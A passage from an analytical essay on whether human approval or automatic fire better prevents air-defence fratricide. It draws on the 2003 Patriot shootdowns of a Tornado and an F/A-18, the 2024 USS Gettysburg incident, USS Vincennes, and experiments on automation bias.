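Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18Cs were returning from a bombing mission to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of them. Near Karbala they came within range of the Patriot battalion, which was defending the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced on Baghdad. Riggs had heard intelligence officers tell the battalion to expect heavy attacks there with chemical warheads.

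According to Hawley, Patriot then reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director, the officer running the battalion's control centre, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed on White's jet, which happened to be there.

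White saw the launch. According to NBC News, Navy officials told his father that White had reported two white flashes in his night-vision equipment and tried to evade, and that the missiles reached him in less than ten seconds. The other F/A-18 returned safely.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after the launch, when the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight, and the timing supports him. The director had ten seconds before the missiles arrived to notice that they had left launchers he thought he was only preparing, work out why, doubt a track that his whole unit believed in, and have the missiles aborted. A person could hardly do all that in time without having practised it.

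### Where the accounts disagree

The summary that Central Command released in December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death, gave a different account. As described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary said that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's control centre, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also took the jet for a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. Each report made everyone else "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The control centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors.

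That version includes no unintended launch. But NBC News quoted the summary more closely on this point. The control centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two missiles launched, and soldiers had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". The summary did not specify which procedures. An order about a battery's status is much closer to Hawley's story than an order to fire is. The Post's reporter may have reported the first as the second, a natural mistake for anyone who did not know that the battery was in automatic mode.

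CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US Navy, gives a third account. Like Hawley, it says the operator ordered the firing units to switch to "operate". The system engaged automatically a few seconds later. But CNA says that Patriot was tracking White's actual jet, not a ghost, and misclassified it as a ballistic missile. An E-3 airborne warning plane had followed both jets and reported them as friendly, but Patriot listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the E-3's. The operator had not been watching the available information and did not examine the track before giving the order.

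The main open question is whether Patriot misclassified a real jet as a missile or displayed a false missile track near one. Riggs's unnamed sources said the control centre's screen showed one ballistic missile and one unknown object. Two jets were in the area, so this fits CNA's account, in which Patriot had classified one of them as the missile. If the missile had been a false track, the screen should have shown two jets as well, unless the radar had missed one. But Postol's claim that the interceptors made large course corrections fits a false track better, because an interceptor sent to the jet's true position would not need them. Neither argument is strong. The sources do not even agree on which aircraft White was flying, since CNA says that Patriot hit the lead jet and Riggs says that the lead jet survived.

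Better records might have answered the question, but Riggs reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. The Defense Science Board also noted that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

The answer determines what a careful operator could have discovered. Patriot's display has a tab that shows details of a track, including its speed. If the track was a mislabelled jet, the tab should have shown within a few seconds that it was moving much too slowly to be a ballistic missile. If it was a ghost, the tab might have shown the speed of a missile and made the operator more confident. In that case, only outside evidence would have helped, such as the E-3's report of two friendly jets close to where the interceptors were about to go. Riggs says that the interceptors were launched before anyone could check the data.

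Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley says the Army's board recommended a reprimand. The simplest explanation is that someone senior rejected the recommendation. The head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings, but the command's spokeswoman did not know the outcome.

### Two crews that did not fire

If Riggs's sources are right, the second F/A-18 was nearly shot down too. Its classification on the screens also changed from unknown object to ballistic missile. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, had orders to launch. Its officers, who had more time because they were farther away, waited to look more closely at the flight data and did not shoot.

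The next day Echo Battery's radar showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the control centre, so it had authority to fire without confirmation. Its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. According to Riggs's sources, the tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

These stories come from anonymous soldiers who spoke to a reporter who had left the battery by then, and he is not reliable on every detail. He wrote that both downed jets had appeared as ballistic missiles, but in the same article he wrote that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile. The RAF Board said it had appeared as an anti-radiation missile. Still, Alpha Battery's decision is the best reported example from the war of human judgement preventing a fratricide.

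Echo's decision is harder to praise without reservation. The soldiers were right to ignore the fifteen tracks if all of them were false. But they ignored every missile on the screen because of one terrible night, and they might well have ignored a real sixteenth one too. A crew that no longer trusts its system is less likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft, but it is also less likely to stop a missile aimed at the division it is defending.

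### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board began its review in August 2003 and finished in June 2004. It considered Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened their assigned areas. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Board then set out three shortfalls behind the fratricides.

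The first was that Mode 4 IFF performed poorly. The second was the lack of a shared picture of the sky, which left a battery "very much alone". The third was that Patriot operated largely automatically, in a way suited to a much heavier missile attack.

For this third problem the Board recommended "more operator involvement and control", with changes to software, displays and training to make that possible. It expected that in future wars Patriot would have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time, and it wanted operators to have more oversight of the system's major actions when that happened.

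When MIT Technology Review asked Raytheon about the shootings, a company spokesman correctly replied that two of the three main shortfalls the Board listed went beyond Patriot. He did not discuss the third, which concerned Patriot itself. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's testing office, thought the software was the weak point and doubted that Raytheon fully understood it. His opinion was informed, but he offered no inside evidence from 2003.

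The first of the three shortfalls matters most in the Tornado case, because a reply from the aircraft's transponder would have saved it. The second and third explain more of the F/A-18 case. That jet's transponder does not appear in any of the public findings. The crew of an E-3 knew the jet was friendly, but the battalion did not connect that information with its own tracks, and an order that did not mention firing caused its launchers to fire.

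An Army briefing on the lessons of the war reached some of the same conclusions before the Board did. It found that too few aircraft were positively identified in exercises and that Patriot's control officers, after 12 years of training mainly for ballistic missiles, had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. Government Executive reported that the briefing recommended manual over automatic operation, and quoted the line "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". In that line, "autonomous" may mean working without a headquarters, in whatever mode, as it does in the RAF Board's summary. Isolation and automatic operation were separate problems in 2003, when an isolated crew shot down the Tornado by its own decision and a well-connected battalion shot down the F/A-18 in automatic mode.

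### Taking away the authority to fire

Riggs reported that before these incidents, in the first days of the invasion, Patriot battalions were "weapons free", which he said meant that a battalion could launch without approval from above. He saw no change in this after weeks of false tracks.

After the second shooting, the Air Force required its specific approval for every shot. This removed the loose self-defence rules, which the RAF Board had treated as a cause of the Tornado's loss.

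This moved the decision to people with better evidence, because the Air Force's controllers could draw on the airborne warning planes, one of which had correctly identified White's jet. The alternative, which the Defense Science Board wanted, was to send that evidence down to the batteries. That would have avoided the delay, but it needed links and software that did not exist. The Air Force could change the rules of engagement at once.

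The delay weakened missile defence. In the illustrative case of a ballistic missile detected at 100 kilometres, a crew had about 30 seconds for its own checks. With the new step, it also had to call the Air Force and receive the controller's decision in that time. A busy radio or a question from the controller would use up the 30 seconds. A battery facing an anti-radiation missile would have been even worse off, since it had to ask permission to protect itself.

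Hawley's judgement that the change effectively took Patriot out of action may be a little strong, because a controller could have given approval early if other sensors had warned of a launch. But no public evidence shows that this arrangement could have worked in time, and Patriot fired no more missiles in that war.

The restriction continued after the war, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot under similar rules. The Army had also changed the launch decision process so that more people oversee it, and had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, though it had not made the training much longer. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

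To address its own part of the problem, the RAF planned to fit a new IFF system to its whole fleet of Tornado GR4s by mid-2007, FlightGlobal reported. A senior RAF source told the magazine that Patriot's targeting criteria were so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet them. An aircraft with the new system would still face that risk if its transponder failed.

The crew that shot down the Tornado complied with a simple rule of human authorisation. A person had about a minute to consider one particular track and approved the shot. This review did not catch the error because the crew had no information that could contradict the system's label, had not been trained to question it and had no encouragement to wait. The result would have been the same if Patriot had been in a mode that required approval for every kind of target.

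On 2 April the battalion kept its launchers on standby as an extra check, meant to prevent another shootdown like the Tornado's. Nothing could fire during the standby. But ending it let the system fire on whatever it had already labelled as a missile, without anyone approving that particular shot. If Hawley is right, the officer who ordered the end of the standby thought he would still get to decide whether to fire.

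## What an operator's approval can catch

The crew that shot down the Tornado approved the shot without catching the error. Supporters of human authorisation can rightly reply that crews often know more about a track than that one did. The value of approval then depends on what a particular crew knows, how long it has to decide and whether it dares to disagree.

### What a person can add

An operator can consider information that the computer ignores when it classifies a track, such as how the war is going. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that allied forces quickly won control of the air over Iraq in 2003. Most of what Patriot crews saw was therefore friendly. An operator who knows this has reason to doubt that a track labelled as a missile really is one, even before examining it. The operator may also remember that the same radar showed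 a false missile yesterday, or know that two jets are due back in the next few minutes.

A person who doubts a track can wait for it to change. The Tornado's label would probably have changed if the crew that shot it down had waited, and Alpha Battery reportedly avoided shooting down a second F/A-18 by taking longer to examine the flight data.

Engineers could build some of this into the software. The system could hold fire for ten seconds, check again whether the track is moving fast enough to be a ballistic missile, or look for the same object on a second radar. If engineers can specify a check in advance, a computer will usually carry it out faster than a person and won't skip it under stress. Human approval is therefore most valuable against mistakes that nobody foresaw, which are also the hardest to train people for.

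Supporters also argue that someone should be answerable for each shot. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, treats accountability as one of the ethical pitfalls of systems that help people decide, focusing on military systems. An operator who expects to explain a decision afterwards may take more care over it. But the officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the loss of the F/A-18 seems to have thought he was only preparing his launchers, and punishing him would not have helped the next crew tell a jet from a missile.

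Fear of blame can also make a shot more or less likely, depending on the mode. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If a shot needs approval, an operator worried about blame will tend to withhold it, so a real missile may get through. If he has only a veto, he will tend not to use it, and the system will fire. When the track looks like an anti-radiation missile, his own life is also at stake, which may well matter more to him than any reprimand.

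### When approval adds nothing

Requiring approval saves lives only if the operator rejects wrong labels much more often than correct ones. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the tracks labelled as missiles are really friendly aircraft. The operator rejects a fraction *a* of these wrong labels, and also mistakenly rejects a fraction *b* of the correct ones. Let *F* again be the lives lost when the crew shoots down a friend and *M* the lives lost when a missile gets through. If every shot hits, approval saves *aqF* lives per label on average and costs *b*(1 − *q*)*M*. It is worth having when

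*a* / *b* > (1 − *q*)*M* / (*qF*).

In 2003 two of the eleven tracks that Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft. At that ratio, if a missile would kill as many people as a mistaken shot, an operator's approval saves lives overall only if the share of wrong labels he catches is more than 4.5 times the share of real missiles he rejects. An operator who catches half of the wrong labels can therefore reject up to about 11 per cent of the real missiles before his approval loses more lives than it saves. If a missile would kill ten times as many people as a mistaken shot, the limit is only about 1 per cent. Rejecting a real missile loses fewer lives on average if the interceptor often misses, because the shot might have saved nobody.

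If the operator has nothing to go on except the label, he can't tell a jet labelled as a missile from a real missile with the same label, so he can only reject both at the same rate. That makes *a* equal to *b* and the left-hand side equal to 1, well short of 4.5. Every rejection then loses more lives on average than it saves. He does best to approve everything, so the approval requirement only adds a delay.

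To do better than the computer, the operator needs information that differs between jets and missiles and that the computer has not already used. A report from an airborne warning plane, a second radar or the day's flight plans would qualify. A missing IFF reply adds nothing new if the computer has already used it to produce the label. A second officer looking at the same screen adds little for the same reason.

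An operator also needs time to get information about a track. Hawley put the decision to fire on the Tornado at less than 10 seconds, while the RAF Board of Inquiry said the crew had about a minute. Both may be right if the crew had a minute but used less than 10 seconds of it. In 10 seconds an operator can read a track's speed, but he probably can't call a neighbouring battery and get an answer.

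The operator needs the skill to recognise a returning jet on the display and to know which mistakes the system tends to make. He also needs permission to disagree with the system. If his instructors have taught him to fire early and trust it, and his rules allow him to shoot on the system's label alone, he takes a personal risk by holding fire.

A crew needs all four at once, which is harder than it sounds. If a crew had each of them on 80 per cent of occasions, independently of the others, it would have all four only 41 per cent of the time. (The 80 per cent is invented. In practice a badly supported crew is likely to lack several of them together.)

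### What the Army found in its Patriot crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried about what he called their "absolute trust in automation".

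Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiries into the two shootings, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train and operate. This was a case study of two accidents, with no comparison group of crews that had avoided one, so it can show plausible causes but not how much each contributed.

The team traced the crews' trust partly to their training. According to Hawley, the Army taught soldiers to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment or pack it for a move. Crews learned routines, and evaluators tested them on the same ones. Crews that performed well believed they were ready for combat, although they had had little practice with tracks that did not fit the routines. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

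The main argument for having an operator is that the engagement rules were brittle, so the Army needed people who could handle unusual cases. Hawley argues that rote training made the operators brittle in the same sense, which undermines that argument. An operator who has learned only to carry out a drill when the system labels a target a missile will miss much the same cases as the software.

Experience might have made up for this, but the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at both the battery and the battalion. After the 1991 war it had reduced its crews' experience and training. In 2017 Hawley still thought operators moved on before they became truly proficient.

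He considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for hours while nothing happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour.

Unlike the subjects in Mackworth's vigilance tests, a Patriot operator has a system that draws his attention to a threatening track. Both crews in 2003 noticed the "missile". An inattentive operator is more likely to lose awareness of everything else, such as which jets went out and which are due back. He then has to work this out in the minute of panic, when he needs it to judge whether the system has labelled the track correctly.

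The team recommended re-examining the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the system, made the final decision to fire. Hawley specified that uncritically accepting the system's recommendation would not count as making that decision. The team also recommended developing more expert crews.

Hawley's best-known conclusion, from 2017, is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. He was writing about people who supervise a system and intervene when it goes wrong. The Pentagon has long required "positive human control" over such systems, but in his experience nobody has clearly defined the term, and "a warm body at the system's control station" has often satisfied the requirement.

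The conclusion is only partly true of semi-automatic systems, though others have extended it to them. A poorly trained operator who approves every shot turns a semi-automatic system into an automatic one. But if he freezes or leaves the console, the system does not fire. Requiring approval therefore gives friendly aircraft some protection even with a bad crew, but only because the crew would also fail to shoot at missiles.

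Hawley would keep the automation because he thinks crews need it against saturation attacks. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it, by working through hard cases that stretch their understanding of it. He admits that simulators are poor at reproducing the extreme situations where skilled intervention matters most, and that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work.

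### Experiments on approval and trust

Drone simulations have compared approval with a veto more directly. In one, a single operator managed four highly autonomous armed drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. The experimenters varied the pace of the mission and gave the operator four levels of computer support. At the most automated level, where the operator had only a veto, performance was best on several measures, but the drones mistakenly destroyed friendly targets more often.

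The evidence that operators perform better with a veto is mixed. In a simulated search for targets with remotely operated vehicles, operators did better when they had to approve the computer's proposals than when they had only a veto or controlled the vehicles manually. Requiring approval does not reliably prevent complacency either. In another pair of experiments, on a supervisory task outside air defence, people became complacent about an automated aid however much of the work it did. Managing several drones involves a good deal of planning, whereas a Patriot operator may have to judge a single track within seconds.

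Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a task closer to identification. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

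Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of those rounds. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a machine. The pattern fits the worry about briefly trained crews, but the differences are modest, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from the rest in many other ways.

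It is also unclear how much of the switching was bias. In five practice rounds without time pressure, participants got an average of 2.65 right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Since they did little better than guessing, they had no good reason to prefer their own answers to the algorithm's.

In the 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the others. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the others did so in 9.0 per cent.

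Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent in the study's statistical model. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI, so something else about the cadets may have helped, perhaps their military training. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. The other group changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Like the cadets, an air defence crew should trust a system according to its record.

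The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The rate at which they rejected useful advice was probably lower, because the figure seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. The figure therefore probably does not mean that an operator would refuse to fire on real missiles at anything like that rate, which would be disastrous.

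The time limits in these experiments are realistic, since Vice Admiral Cooper said destroyer captains have about 9 to 15 seconds to decide. But participants looked at the shapes of wings and tails instead of a symbol on a radar display, and nobody was shooting at them. They also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas a Patriot operator sees the label first. Judging first probably makes people harder to mislead, so real crews may be more vulnerable than the cadets were. It might help if the display showed a track's speed, height and route for a few seconds before the label, but neither experiment compared the two orders, and the delay would use up some of the operator's time.

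None of the participants were trained air defence operators. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They also cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for air defence, improving the classification software will reduce the number of wrong labels but make crews less likely to catch those that remain.

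### How the Army and the Navy use similar automation

Patriot and Aegis offer their crews much the same settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists them side by side.

| What the computer does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the object and leaves identification to the crew | Manual identification | Manual identification |
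| Identifies the track | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine |
| Picks out threats and waits for the crew to fire | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" doctrine |
| Fires unless the crew stops it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's use of these settings favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy's favoured human ones. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, reversing the Army's original advice. On the Navy's Aegis, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track during an engagement, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

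In a 1991 training manual, the Navy also warned its sailors that a missing IFF reply might mean a faulty IFF set, and told them to get as many air units as possible to look at the contact. This is sound advice, because it sends the crew to find independent information. But the Navy went on to say that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed this instruction in a sky full of friendly aircraft could make much the same mistake as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

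The comparison suggests that the Navy's approach is safer but can't establish it. Kahn and colleagues give no accident rates, and they compare a Navy manual from 1991 with Army guidance from 2002. A cruiser also has room for a large team, while two people in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements. Favouring human decisions can also fail. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from the system and shot down an airliner.

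The Army tried an arrangement similar to the Navy's in 2006, when it tested a Patriot software upgrade together with a new Fire Coordination Center. This was a larger command post at battalion level, which Hawley compares to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. A team with a wider view of the sky was meant to decide whether to fire. But the test unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard of performance, and fratricides, dropped tracks and wrongly matched tracks were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided.

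## Aircraft shot down on a human decision

On US Navy ships with Aegis, several qualified people examine a track and the captain decides whether to fire, which is much how Patriot's critics wanted the Army to run its batteries. Crews working this way have still shot down aircraft that posed no threat. In 1988 the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes chose to fire on an airliner and destroyed it, and in 2024 the captain of another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, chose to fire at two American jets that were coming in to land. These cases are harder for supporters of human authorisation to explain than the loss of the Tornado, because a cruiser has far more people and information than the isolated Patriot battery had.

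### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

Gettysburg directed air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to fight the Houthis. The Navy released its investigation a year later with many passages blacked out. Most of the following timeline comes from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which drew on the investigation. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes the change of watch and the helicopter landing. The times appear to be in Universal Time, three hours behind local time in the Red Sea, where it was already 22 December.

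- At about 17:00 on 21 December the strike group launched air strikes on Yemen.
- From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, the Link 16 data link was down.
- The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, and commanders switched more of the strike jets to defending the ships. Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern.
- As the jets returned, a new watch took over in Gettysburg's combat information centre. The ship also reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land.
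- At 23:25 Gettysburg fired at the first jet. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what had been marked as an enemy missile, and then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us."
- Within about a minute of the first launch, Gettysburg fired at a second jet.
- For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire.

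The first jet was an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit and were rescued from the sea. The second crew saw the explosion, lit their afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile fired at them passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

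The aircrew said that they saw the second missile's motor burn out, felt their aircraft shake as the missile went by and watched it explode in the water. Their account is less reassuring than that of The Washington Times (2025), which wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact". That wording might suggest that somebody on the ship aborted it.

### What the screens showed and what the captain chose

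Gettysburg's equipment failed to show that the two jets were friendly, and its displays marked them as "unknown". The watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain decided to engage. In the Patriot shootings, by contrast, the computer itself labelled a track as a missile.

They had reasons for their mistake. The strike group had spent several hours defending itself against real missiles and drones, as Fabey noted in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*. Observers on the cruiser also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, an unknown object flying towards the ships would almost certainly have been hostile.

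The ship's IFF was faulty, and the new watch did not know it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of intermittent failures, which included old IFF data staying on the screen and Mode 5 replies not appearing. The watch therefore probably took a missing reply as much stronger evidence of a missile than it was. To use invented figures, a missing reply raises the odds of a missile a hundredfold if one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to reply, but only doubles them if a faulty set loses half of the friendly replies.

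The Navy's investigators nevertheless concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him recover it, so he fired without having all of that information in mind. The investigators still held him responsible, partly because he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and his crew's proficiency.

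The threshold *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*) helps to show what went wrong. Two people were in each jet, so *F* is 2. If *M* is 37, the number killed on USS Stark, the threshold is about 5 per cent. By this crude measure, a captain who thought there was a one in ten chance of a missile would have been right to fire. Telling captains to be surer before they shoot would therefore generally be poor advice. Gettysburg's captain needed a better estimate of *p*, and he could have got one from the people and equipment around him.

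Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quoted the finding that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shooting. They failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The investigators did not accept that the speed of the attack explained the error.

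### Who else knew

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more specific account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. When the radar picked it up again, someone identified it as an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act on it.

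Eyer published this more than nine months before the Navy released its report, and he did not name his informants. The official findings support his general outline, including the trouble with Mode 5 and with the Link 16 messages that give an aircraft's position and identity, but they do not publicly confirm what each operator knew. If he is right, at least three people had evidence that could have saved the jet, but none of it reached the captain in a form that changed his mind.

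He also said the orders that night allowed the ships to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Such an order makes every IFF fault dangerous, because the ships may fire on a friendly aircraft if the equipment fails to identify it.

The admiral in charge of the strike group could have overruled the captain. Under what the Navy calls command by negation, a subordinate acts on his own authority unless the senior officer stops him. The admiral therefore had only a veto, and as with a Patriot operator's veto, the firing could continue unless he used it.

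According to Task & Purpose, the investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. That was a lot to expect if he learned of the mistake only when the ship fired the first missile, because he would have had about a minute to work out what was happening. It was more reasonable to expect his staff to know beforehand which of their own jets were still in the air. An order to stop would have been useful even after the second launch, since the ship had targeted a third jet.

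### The equipment and the training

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed the shooting to a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, all of which are human failings. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures had contributed, although the same article described the IFF fault and a radar problem on an airborne warning plane. The investigation listed the deficient IFF and data links among the circumstances that made the decision wrong. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, and another said the IFF problem also affected other ships.

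The training criticism is still well founded. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew had taken no part in planning that night's strikes, and members of the watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Without that knowledge, a crew can't use the flying programme to question a track.

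Breaking Defense reported that investigators also blamed people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Automation bias can therefore affect a human decision even when the computer has not classified the target as a missile. In this case, the crew seems to have trusted the absence of a friendly symbol.

### Would automatic fire have spared the jets?

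Aegis might have held fire under an automatic rule that required a target to be flying at the speed of a cruise missile. A Super Hornet about to land on a carrier flies at roughly 70 metres per second, and many anti-ship missiles fly at 250 or more. But the jets may have been flying much faster when Gettysburg fired, and the public accounts do not give their speeds. The second crew also accelerated to escape, which would have made their jet look more like a missile.

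A looser rule, such as one that fired on any unidentified object approaching the ships, would have done no better. It would probably have fired at the third jet too, if that jet met the same conditions. Nobody has explained publicly why the crew spared that jet, so it is not certain that human judgement saved it. But a person could at least understand the radio call to stop shooting, while an automatic rule would have continued until somebody switched it off.

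Eyer said that Aegis also checks the crew's decision, by automatically querying the target's IFF before any missile launch and blocking the shot if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. This is sensible, since the crew and the computer must both be wrong before the ship fires at a friendly aircraft. But on Gettysburg their errors were not independent, because a fault in handling IFF data could mislead the crew and disable the safeguard at the same time.

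### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The cruiser Vincennes had been fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a routine flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai along a designated commercial airway. Two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner eight nautical miles away, at 13,500 feet, and killed all 290 people aboard. Shooting down a civil airliner is not fratricide, but the case is included here because the ship's computer had largely correct data about the aircraft and the crew misread them.

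The Aegis system on Vincennes recorded the airliner as climbing, but many people in the ship's combat information centre believed it was descending towards them, which would have suggested an attack. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit Stark in the same waters and killed 37 sailors, and nobody on Vincennes wanted to wait too long, as Stark's captain had.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, attributed much of the gap between the data and the crew's accounts to stress. His report described how an early indication that the aircraft might be an Iranian F-14 fighter led people to interpret later information as evidence of the attack they expected. On this view, the crew failed to register the correct data available to them.

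Dotterway disagreed in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. She compared the heights, ranges and speeds that the ship recorded with those that witnesses remembered, and interviewed the captain, Will Rogers. Her analysis supported his explanation, which involved a problem with track numbers and a second aircraft. In the usual version of this explanation, the airliner's track received a new number when the ships' systems merged their data, and its old number went to an American military aircraft descending somewhere else. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen accurate data for the military aircraft instead of the airliner.

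This would explain how several people could remember a descent without all of them having misread a screen under stress. It would also make the error easier to fix, for instance by barring the system from reusing a track number during an engagement. But the thesis relied on unclassified material and on the account of a captain who had an obvious interest in the answer. The statistical comparison can show that the crew's memories resemble the track of another aircraft, but not that anyone called up that track before the missiles were fired. Both explanations may be partly right, since a tense crew is less likely to notice that a track number has changed.

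Other critics thought both explanations focused too much on the last few minutes. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, had watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He later criticised Vincennes for behaving aggressively in the weeks before the shooting. His judgement that morning is good evidence that an experienced officer could read the situation correctly. But his ship was not in the gunfight, and he was not responsible for defending Vincennes.

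Firing required far more certainty here than on Gettysburg. If *F* is 290 and *M* is again 37, a captain should be about 89 per cent sure of an attack before firing. Rogers believed he was facing a fighter, so he did not apply such a threshold. The formula is useful only if the person using it remembers that the object might be an airliner.

Nobody can tell from a single reading of 13,500 feet whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, so the crew needed two readings of the same track. At a climb of 2,000 feet a minute, a plausible rate for an airliner after take-off, readings 15 seconds apart would differ by 500 feet. A computer could compare the readings continuously and show "climbing" next to the aircraft's symbol, which would have spared a busy crew the calculation.

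An automatic system set to fire only on descending or low-flying aircraft would therefore not have fired on Flight 655. One set to fire on any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles might have shot it down. Automation would have made the airliner safer only if the officers who wrote the rule had included a condition that an airliner was unlikely to meet. Those officers were worried about another attack like the one on USS Stark, and might have written a broader rule.

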